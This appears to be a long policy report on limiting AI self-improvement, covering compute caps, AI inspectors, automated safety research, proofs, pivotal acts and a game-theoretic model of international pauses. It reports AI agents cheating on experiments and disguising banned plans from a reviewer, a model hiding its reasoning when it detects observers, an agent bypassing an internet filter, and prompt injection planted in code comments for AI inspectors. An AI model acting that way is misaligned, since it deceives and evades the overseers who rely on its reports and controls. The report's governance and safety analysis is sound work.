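| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers would get far more computing power than before, so this would be less of a sacrifice than a shutdown. A similar proposal from the think tank IFP would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would get incentives to move resources to safety or to spreading existing AI.

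Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The size of the delay depends mostly on how research speed responds to compute. For illustration, take their example company and cut its share from 64% to 15%, which leaves it with less than a quarter of its research compute. If speed is proportional to the square root of compute, research falls to 48% of its former speed. An intelligence explosion that was 11 months away would then be 23 months away, a delay of one year. If speed depends less on compute, the same cap buys less time:

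| How speed depends on compute | Research speed after the cut | Time to an explosion without the cap, for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 23% | 4 months |
| Square root | 48% | 11 months |
| Power of 0.3 | 65% | 22 months |

This calculation ignores growth in the company's total compute, which would weaken any cap set as a percentage of that compute. If a company doubled its chips every year, its compute for capabilities research would return to its pre-cap level after about two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the absolute amount.

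Larsen and Dean call their one-year delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover or the other problems of RSI. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's international agreement or the AI Futures Project's own plan for one. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail, because they published quickly.

They are more confident in the disclosure, since nearly every method of slowing AI would benefit from it. Without it, a company could follow a restriction on some of its chips and hide the rest. The same log could help enforce a waiting period, because an auditor could search it for capabilities jobs that used a new model too early.

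Lifland and colleagues had proposed a stricter allocation in August. American companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The government would adjust these minimums as it measured the capabilities of frontier models. As a stopgap, it could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, in effect a temporary pause. Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could order this pause today with hardly any preparation.

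Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself, as judged by independent assessors, for example to a maximum existential risk of 1% a month. This is less cautious than it sounds, because a constant 1% a month adds up to 11% over a year. A risk limit would let a company with a strong safety case move faster, but they acknowledge that judgements of risk are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them.

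### The border between safety and capabilities research

All of these rules except the temporary pause favour safety research, but much of that research also makes models more capable. For example, a model that is good at finding mistakes in code can monitor other models for sabotage. Developers can also use it to grade answers during reinforcement learning, which makes the model being trained better at programming.

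Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic draws this line itself, though Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge it. Larsen and Dean would count any work that helps capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. That would make cheating harder, but useful safety projects with side effects would have to compete for the 15%. Lifland and colleagues would avoid the classification by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company could still use its safety allocation to improve its models, but its competitors would get the improvements too, and serious violations would be easy to notice.

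An inspector can't see any of this from outside the building. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* criticizes Amodei for using the SALT treaties as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, because those treaties capped missiles, which satellites could count. Enforcement would therefore depend on people inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but Mowshowitz finds that they haven't fully done so, partly to protect their intellectual property. Companies might be less resistant to an audit of compute, because the auditor could publish a few percentages without revealing how they train their models.

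## Could AI below general intelligence help enforce the limit?

An auditor checking whether a company kept to a waiting period or a cap on research compute has to read a huge number of job logs and a lot of code. AI can already do this kind of reading, and some people would like it to do much more, including safety research and part of the negotiating between governments. All of these ideas require AI to become good enough to help enforce the limit before it becomes too dangerous to use, because otherwise people would have to exceed the limit to get the help.

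### The window

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), uses "sweet spot" for the period when frontier AI can radically improve people's ability to deal with AI's risks but has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He hopes AI will help people build new systems safely, judge how risky they are, and restrain development when it becomes too risky. Enforcing a limit is a form of restraint, but better safety research would also affect how long the limit has to last.

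Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up the work of making AI more capable. In the safety loop, AI that people can use safely speeds up safety work, which lets them safely use more capable AI. He wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to slow it down.

Suppose a single scale could measure AI's ability. If AI becomes helpful at level H and dangerous at level D, and ability rises at speed v, the window lasts

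(D − H) / v

If progress doubles in speed, as METR thinks it roughly has at Anthropic, a window that would have lasted two years lasts one. Better precautions widen the window by raising D. A limit between H and D would keep it open for as long as the limit held, so AI might help enforce a limit that gives it more time to help. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that time also matters for alignment research, even if AI does all of it.

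A real window would have a less clear start and end, because AI may be ready for one task years before another, and the dangers also arrive at different times. Current models are already dangerous in the hands of hackers, but they are far from able to disempower humanity. Governments may therefore disagree about whether the window has closed or only just opened, depending on whether they mainly fear cyberattacks or loss of control.

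Carlsmith suggests that if governments will only tolerate a short pause, they might do best to take it during the window when AI can help make good use of the time, since an earlier pause would leave most of the work to people. But he also notes that early restraint could make later restraint easier, because governments would already have practice and some of the infrastructure. He thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who promises to develop AI quickly up to the danger point and then stop.

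The leaders of MIRI rejected the whole approach, at least as of early 2024. Carlsmith quotes their view that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment, which would probably require a long pause. Connor Leahy and others objected that same year that the plan has an "ordering error", because AI has to be aligned before anyone can safely use it to work on alignment. These objections are much weaker against AI that checks logs than against AI that invents new theories of alignment.

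One commenter on the forum version of *AI for AI safety* complained that Carlsmith classifies people's objections rather than the ways real systems would fail. The criticism is fair, since the essay contains no experiments. The best way to answer it is to look at particular tasks.

### Inspectors that forget what they read

Trade secrets are a big obstacle to inspection because human inspectors can't unlearn what they have read, but an AI inspector could. Carlsmith lists trustworthy, privacy-preserving inspection among the things AI might provide, and Scher's proposal to have AI read companies' code relies on the same advantage.

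To set this up, two governments might first agree on a rule, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and on which AI model would check compliance. The company being checked would load its code and job logs onto a sealed computer on its own premises. The model would look for a forbidden run and check that the logged jobs matched the code and the hours the chips had run. It would output yes or no, and the operators would then erase its memory. One answer a day for ten years comes to about 3,650 bits, or less than 500 bytes, so even a corrupt inspector couldn't use the answers to smuggle out a 200-gigabyte model.

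*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a small working example of AI enforcing rules on other AI. AI agents carried out safety research, and a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed their code before each experiment ran. It rejected the code if the agent had used test data, copied answers from a frontier model or had a larger model generate its training data. A separate monitor compared the code with the agent's written description and rejected it if the two differed materially. Any edit to approved code required another review. An inspector of real training runs would need to make much the same checks.

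After the runs, a further check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 experiments, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan. The check had access to the agents' chains of thought, where some had stated what they were hiding. A company hiding an illegal training run would not give inspectors such a record. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the check caught.

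A company could hide things from the inspector or try to trick it. For example, it could write an instruction in a code comment for any AI reading the code to report that all is well. This is called prompt injection, and it works because language models receive instructions and data in the same form. An inspector also sees only what the company gives it, so it can't replace a count of chips.

Each government could supply its own AI inspector. If the two inspectors each missed 10% of violations independently, both would miss only 1%. But developers train most language models on similar text, so a trick that fools one may well fool the other, and in the worst case both would miss the same 10%.

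### Safety research with a score

A conditional stop ends when people can show that the next systems are safe, so faster safety research would shorten it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that roughly 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and six times that by 2025, still a small fraction of AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says companies fear that people will get "left in the dust" unless AI takes over the safety work. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks nobody is ready to align systems smarter than people. He is more hopeful about building a model that people can trust with alignment research and that is as good at it as they are.

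Chen and colleagues tested a narrow version of this idea. They chose ten well-known faults in language models, including deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, four AI agents surveyed the published research, then five others tried to train the fault out of a small open-weight model. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each of these five proposed a method, wrote it up, got its code approved, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and shared the result with the other agents. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

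The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. Raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a perfect score of 1, for example, closed half the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third scored zero. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

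The agents reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They nearly always helped in audits where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But when the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so the result depended on people choosing a good set of tests.

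For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

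This comparison favours the agents. Unlike the humans, they could see their scores and try again. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, so the agents had very little to beat. The agents needed 8.6 hours on the other four. Their figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. If random error in the scores had a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

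Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model than Claude Opus 4.8, tried to improve the behaviour of an early version of Opus that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of 2,400 training examples that raised the score on an audit of all ten faults to 65%. The released version of Opus, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. If weaker models can help to align stronger ones, people can get help with a dangerous system before they build it. But the gap between these two models was small, and Sonnet was trying to raise the score on the same kind of audit used to judge its success.

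### Research without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody gave it a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write a conference paper on the central question of each of two unpublished papers, whose answers it couldn't look up. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question and further money for chips. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

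They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

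Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Neither paper was specifically about safety, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Still, the contrast with the work of Chen and colleagues is striking because their agents ran on the same model. Those agents, too, mostly improved on published ideas. On sycophancy, for instance, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach.

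Safety research depends heavily on judgements that nobody can score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the British government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could lead to disaster even if the AIs doing the research never try to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. Researchers can't measure safety directly, because they can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these prove.

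They then have to combine the evidence, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all three would be wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5%. AI researchers with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. Errors also accumulate over generations. If each safety assessment had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were all right would be about 60%.

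Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make such errors too, but they expect AI's errors to be harder to catch. This is partly because developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers miss. AI can also make mistakes that nobody would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is taking a test. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly worried that researchers might not notice if an AI gave them a subtly wrong theory of how AI systems work.

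### Proof

Mathematical proofs avoid much of this problem because people don't have to trust whoever wrote them. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a small, well-understood program can check each step. People could therefore rely on a proof produced by an AI system they don't trust.

A proof can also cover all of a program's possible inputs, including those that testing can't reach. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years.

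To see what a proof can establish about AI, imagine a simple program that stands between a model and the outside world:

1. Read the stop switch, and halt if it is on.
2. Ask the model for its next action.
3. Carry out the action if it is on a list of permitted ones. Otherwise discard it.
4. Return to step 1.

If someone turns the switch on and leaves it on, the program can carry out at most one more action, because it has to go through step 1 again before the next. This is true whatever the model does, so the proof doesn't require understanding the model.

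In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others proposed a more ambitious version called Guaranteed Safe AI. It needs a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will have only those effects, or at least bounds the probability that it won't. Aguirre supports this in Keep The Future Human and gives an off-switch as one example. He says the approach is feasible now for quite short programs and simple properties, and hopes that AI will extend it to much longer programs and eventually to AI systems. He wants the US government to fund a large programme to develop the methods.

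AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that writing the proofs may not be the hardest part for much longer, but people still have to decide what to prove. A hospital could prove that a program never orders more than a set dose of a drug, because the dose is a number. Proving that the patient will recover would require a complete and accurate mathematical model of the patient. "Does no harm" is even harder to define. The proof about the stop switch also doesn't rule out a model persuading its operator not to use the switch.

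Enforcing a limit, though, may only require proofs of simple properties of short programs. The circuit that checks a chip's licence has a small, exact task, and so does the software that records which jobs ran. The sealed computer for an AI inspector must let out only the agreed answer. Governments could ask for proofs of these properties without anyone having to solve the harder problem of proving that a neural network is safe.

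### Defending against the failures of a limit

A limit probably won't stop everyone. Somebody may train a forbidden model in secret, or misuse an open-weight model that already exists. Stronger defences would reduce the harm when this happens. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed deliberately speeding up protective technologies, an idea he called d/acc. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and Carlsmith explains the "d" as defensive, decentralized or democratic. Buterin applies the idea to many problems, including Covid and authoritarian government, while Carlsmith's version covers only the use of AI labour to deal with the risks of AI.

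AI is already finding software flaws for defenders to fix. Carlsmith and Aguirre want to go further and have AI rewrite existing software in a form that people can prove secure. This would help maintain a limit by making it much harder to steal a model's weights, and harder for a rogue AI to take over other people's computers. But it would also protect violators, because the cyberattacks that MIRI's draft treaty allows as a last resort would be less likely to work against provably secure software.

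Carlsmith suggests defending against engineered pandemics by using AI to develop cheap, rapid diagnostic tests, better disease surveillance and protective equipment, faster vaccines, and far-ultraviolet light that disinfects the air. These measures can shrink an outbreak without stopping every infection. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the measures together need to prevent just over two-thirds of transmissions. They would work against natural diseases too, so governments could justify them even if AI never contributed to a pandemic.

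AI can speed up the design of a lamp or a vaccine much more than its manufacture and distribution. A defence has to reach millions of people, while a new attack may need only a few to carry it out. Governments would therefore have to start work on defences well before the danger arrives, even if AI helps with the research.

### Forecasting and negotiation

A government deciding where to set a limit needs to know how soon AI will reach it. Human forecasters have a mixed record on this, and several underestimated how much AI research would speed up in 2026. Carlsmith thinks forecasting is a promising use of AI because forecasts are easy to score. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04, which is better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Developers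 can train a model on thousands of questions scored this way.

The most important questions, such as whether a model will cause a catastrophe, have no long series of past outcomes to learn from. An AI forecaster with an excellent record on elections and benchmark scores might still be unreliable on them. AI forecasts are probably most useful for nearer-term questions, such as how many months remain before a developer crosses an agreed threshold.

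Carlsmith also suggests that AI could negotiate, find deals that benefit both sides, and design ways to make promises credible. Suppose one country will accept up to 40 inspections a year and another demands at least 25. If neither reveals its figure, they may fail to agree, even though any number from 25 to 40 would suit both. Each could give its true figure in confidence to an AI mediator, which would propose 32 and then erase the information it had been given.

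This only works if both sides are honest, and both have reasons not to be. The first country gets fewer inspections by claiming that 28 is its maximum. An AI mediator doesn't remove that temptation, though it could compare many more possible deals than a human diplomat, including ones that trade inspections for something else. A better mediator also won't help unless both governments want an agreement. Carlsmith lists the idea of AI mediation without developing it.

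### The pivotal act

The most extreme proposal is to use a limited AI once, to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. His best-known example, from his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, though he offers it only as a stand-in for the kind of act he means. Such an act would enforce a limit without inspectors or treaties, because the hardware needed to break it would be gone. In a remark Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that performed such a task even if it had a just under 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he considers the stakes so high.

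Yudkowsky nevertheless doubts that a safe AI could enforce the limit. He argues that nobody has named an act that an AI weak enough to be safe could carry out and that would stop everyone else from building AGI. An AI that destroyed the world's processors would have to find them in every country, including at secret sites, and overcome the people protecting them. It would need to plan over long periods, deceive people, and invent new technology, and an AI that could do those things could also escape its builders.

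He doesn't think it would help to have the AI only write the plan and let people carry it out. If the plan involved a new kind of molecular machine, for example, the people checking it could not tell what the machine would do once built. They might not survive a mistake, so they would have to get it right the first time.

The political objection is that a small group would be using force against every other country and company without their consent, and it applies even if the AI works perfectly. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that merely planning such an act makes everyone less safe, because it gives other groups good reason to distrust the planners, race them or attack first. Whoever succeeded would also hold more power than any government has ever had. The draft treaty also permits force, but under rules its members have accepted in advance.

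Carlsmith thinks looking for a single decisive act is misleading. He cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that many smaller contributions can greatly reduce the risk even if none is pivotal. This seems right for enforcing a limit. Inspection, secure software and better safety tests could each make a limit more durable, and none of them requires an AI that can defeat the rest of the world.

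### Whether the help comes before the danger

H and D can be so close together because, as Yudkowsky argues, the more an AI has to achieve by itself against opposition, the more dangerous it must be to succeed. The gap is much wider for tasks where the AI only reads something or produces an answer that people can check, though even the skills needed for those tasks have other uses.

| Use | How people can check the result | What else the same skill allows |
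|---|---|---|
| Inspecting code and logs | Plant known violations and count how many it finds | Disguising a forbidden training run |
| Safety research with a score | Repeat the test on new material | Improving any other ability that has a score |
| Open-ended safety research | Expert judgement, which may be wrong | Inventing more powerful AI |
| Formal proof | Run a small checking program | Securing a secret project against sabotage |
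| Cyber defence | Try to attack the repaired software | Finding flaws to exploit |
| Forecasting | Wait for the outcome | Predicting when inspectors will come |
| Pivotal act | No safe way to check in advance | Taking over |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on AI to do safety research. If someone replaced the deception tests in Chen and colleagues' system with programming tests, its agents would be doing capability research, and they might do it better than safety research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capability researchers usually aim at things they can measure, so they can train a model, test it, adjust and repeat, but safety researchers often can't. Chen and colleagues share this concern, and expect some serious faults to appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow.

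Suppose AI makes measurable work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If 80% of capability research is measurable but only 40% of safety research is, capability research becomes 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.6 times as fast. Safety researchers would get more done each year but still fall further behind capability research. The figures are invented, but the result fits Pachocki's expectation, reported by the Free Press Journal, that AI's help with monitoring will lag behind gains in pretraining.

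This is an argument for setting a limit rather than relying on AI's help instead. If the limit holds, safety researchers can catch up, because the models they study stop changing. But, as Carlsmith recognises, the AI available to help them also stops improving. This would affect inspectors less, because anyone trying to deceive them would normally have to use AI below the limit too. Inspectors would be at a disadvantage only against a violator who had already trained a stronger model.

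Governments would also need a reason to trust the inspector. Its developer could have trained it to overlook certain violations, or it might have goals that nobody intended. Carlsmith is particularly concerned about AI that does most work well but sabotages safety work. Both governments could test the inspector by planting violations in sample code. If they planted 300 and it found them all, its true miss rate would probably be below 1%, but only for the kinds of violation they had thought to plant, and only if it behaved the same way in real inspections.

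An older model may therefore make a better inspector than the newest one. Reading logs doesn't require the most capable model, and older models are generally worse at recognising tests. If the model were also open-weight, both countries could study its parameters, train it on their own examples and confirm that the same version was running on the sealed computer. None of this would prove that the model was honest, but both countries would have about the same grounds for trusting it.

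The help also needs funding, and Carlsmith worries that companies and governments won't put enough into safety work even where AI could do it well.

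## Would companies and states keep to a limit?

Inspectors, human or AI, are useful only if companies and governments have accepted a limit and would rather keep it than break it. Several heads of AI companies say they would slow down if everyone else did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. A month later, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

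### Nobody wants to stop first

While one company holds back, its rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. A company can therefore want a general slowdown and still refuse to go first, as Rodriguez explains. Automated research makes a company that waits fall further behind. If OpenAI stopped for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. If AI could do all of a competitor's research, thousands of copies working around the clock might make several months of progress, at today's pace, in that month.

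Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has said that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable for one company, but if every company had such a rule, the least careful one could end up setting the standard for all of them.

### What the companies did in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew its safeguards, a pledge quoted in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Amodei himself says American AI companies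 are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could nearly always argue that its lead was too small. It did postpone its next pretraining run in November, though no pledge required it to. Restraint is therefore still possible under competition, but nobody can count on it in advance.

OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Rodriguez calls this an expensive and admirable decision. But testers found that Astra detected about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it detected that somebody was reading. OpenAI released Astra even though, Rodriguez reports, the testers had told the company they couldn't say whether it was safe.

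The second pause was broader. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models until October. Both pauses show that a leading company can stop quickly when something has visibly gone wrong. But each pause lasted only weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when to end it.

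AI companies kept releasing models around the time of Amodei's November essay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the reaction to the essay. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing frontier models, saying that they meant to moderate the pace of their work, not halt it. It adds that Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day the essay appeared, after a volatile first week of trading. The essay doesn't seem to have frightened investors off, though one day's rise doesn't prove that they approve of restraint.

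Some critics object to letting companies set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI would judge Anthropic by its lobbying. Common Dreams reports him as saying that the company has supported only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei says he will now make stronger legislation one of his top priorities, which Anthropic could easily demonstrate by endorsing a specific bill.

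The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a shared promise. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Appointing auditors doesn't slow AI development, though they could help verify a limit if the companies agreed on one.

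The companies can't easily write a stronger agreement by themselves, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. A government could bind every company in its own country, but it would face the same problem with other countries.

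### How long two countries could trust each other

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies that problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*. He models two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which he calls diffusion. In the simplest version, its speed is

a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap between the countries, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

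(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Suppose the gap is 10 units, diffusion closes 13.3% of it each month, and the follower's own research adds 0.34 units a month. At first the follower gains 1.67 units a month, fast enough to close the gap in six months. But as the gap narrows, there is less left to copy. With one unit to go, the follower gains only 0.47 a month, and catching up takes 12 months in all. A paused leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its six-month lead suggests.

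The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up are estimates from the AI Futures Project. When Gan fits these estimates with his full model, in which research accelerates, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress.

During a pause, the time a cheating follower would need to catch up with the leader shrinks because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after a year of the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7 months, although the gap between the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

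Gan then asks whether the countries would choose to comply. He gives each outcome a value for a country:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The values combine the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the benefits of surviving, the country's share of control over AI, and any other losses. If both pause, for example, each has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 3 and loses 0.2 by pausing, which gives 2.5. The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, so without monitoring both advance and get 1.0, though both would prefer the 2.5 from both pausing.

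Monitoring gives a country the chance to catch a cheat in time and restart its own programme, which leaves both with 1.0. If p is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating is worth

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This falls below 2.5 when p exceeds about 32%. Modest monitoring can achieve that while the other country has 12 months to respond. As the response time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more, until the inspections cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating. With Gan's figures, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time falls below 6.9 months.

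The date moves a lot when he changes the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
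| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

Matched safety research makes a joint pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. At half the monitoring cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. The example can't test cooperation beyond that point, because a country that cheated later would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted anyway.

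These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, and he chose the cost of monitoring for illustration. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. But in his simulation, a leader that waited out the 36 months would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts in every field. A follower that cheated would therefore have to use its lead before losing it.

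Most governments would also want a stricter standard than deterrence. At a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country would pay for in the example.

The outcome depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then do better to stay paused than to join the race. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. Six months of safety research makes a race safe enough for the threat to be credible, but cooperation still lasts only until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from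 the start, but at the same monitoring cost cooperation fails almost immediately, because a pause is worth so little to each country.

In the model, slowing down alone can lower or raise the risk, depending on how the leader does it. If the follower keeps racing and the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% for a joint pause of that length. But a rule that keeps the leader's newest models out of AI research, like some of the waiting periods proposed for American companies, raises the chance to 87%, because it slows the leader mainly in the last and most dangerous months, when the follower can catch up. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of a catastrophe is 94% even with the leader's 12-month pause.

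### Who wants an agreement

Amodei wants a slower pace but thinks that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in his November essay: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but he now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies in democracies to agree on a pace first. Their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

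Mowshowitz replies that the first reason seems to apply only if China doesn't stop too. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined it. The question is fair because the other two reasons would count against even that pause, and Amodei hasn't explained why he is confident that companies can build such systems safely.

Amodei would also keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China, and Gan's model suggests that these aims partly conflict. Restricting the follower's compute gives the leader longer to respond to cheating. But if the follower concludes from the controls that it would lose a race, it may be less willing to comply. When Gan raises the leader's expected share of control after a race from 50% to 60%, cooperation ends in month 2.9 instead of month 18.9, because the follower gains less from a joint pause and more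 from successful cheating. Protecting the leader's research better may gain more time than restricting compute. Halving the diffusion of research to the follower adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for "building the brakes" even if nobody uses them yet. Some people who oppose restraint admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity can survive only by slowing down. Carlsmith says their plan for those scenarios amounts to dying. He is more hopeful about rules within one country than about international ones. If an international body is to approve new systems as safety improves, its members may have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge what is safe, which a simple halt wouldn't require. He also worries that international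 restraint could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments. An option to stop is still needed, though these concerns make it harder to design.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives the most detailed account of how an agreement might come about, in a scenario it recommends and calls Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, let AI advance to the level of top human experts by 2035, pause there, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, somebody would have built superintelligence in 2030. Both countries declare their compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres where companies train models.

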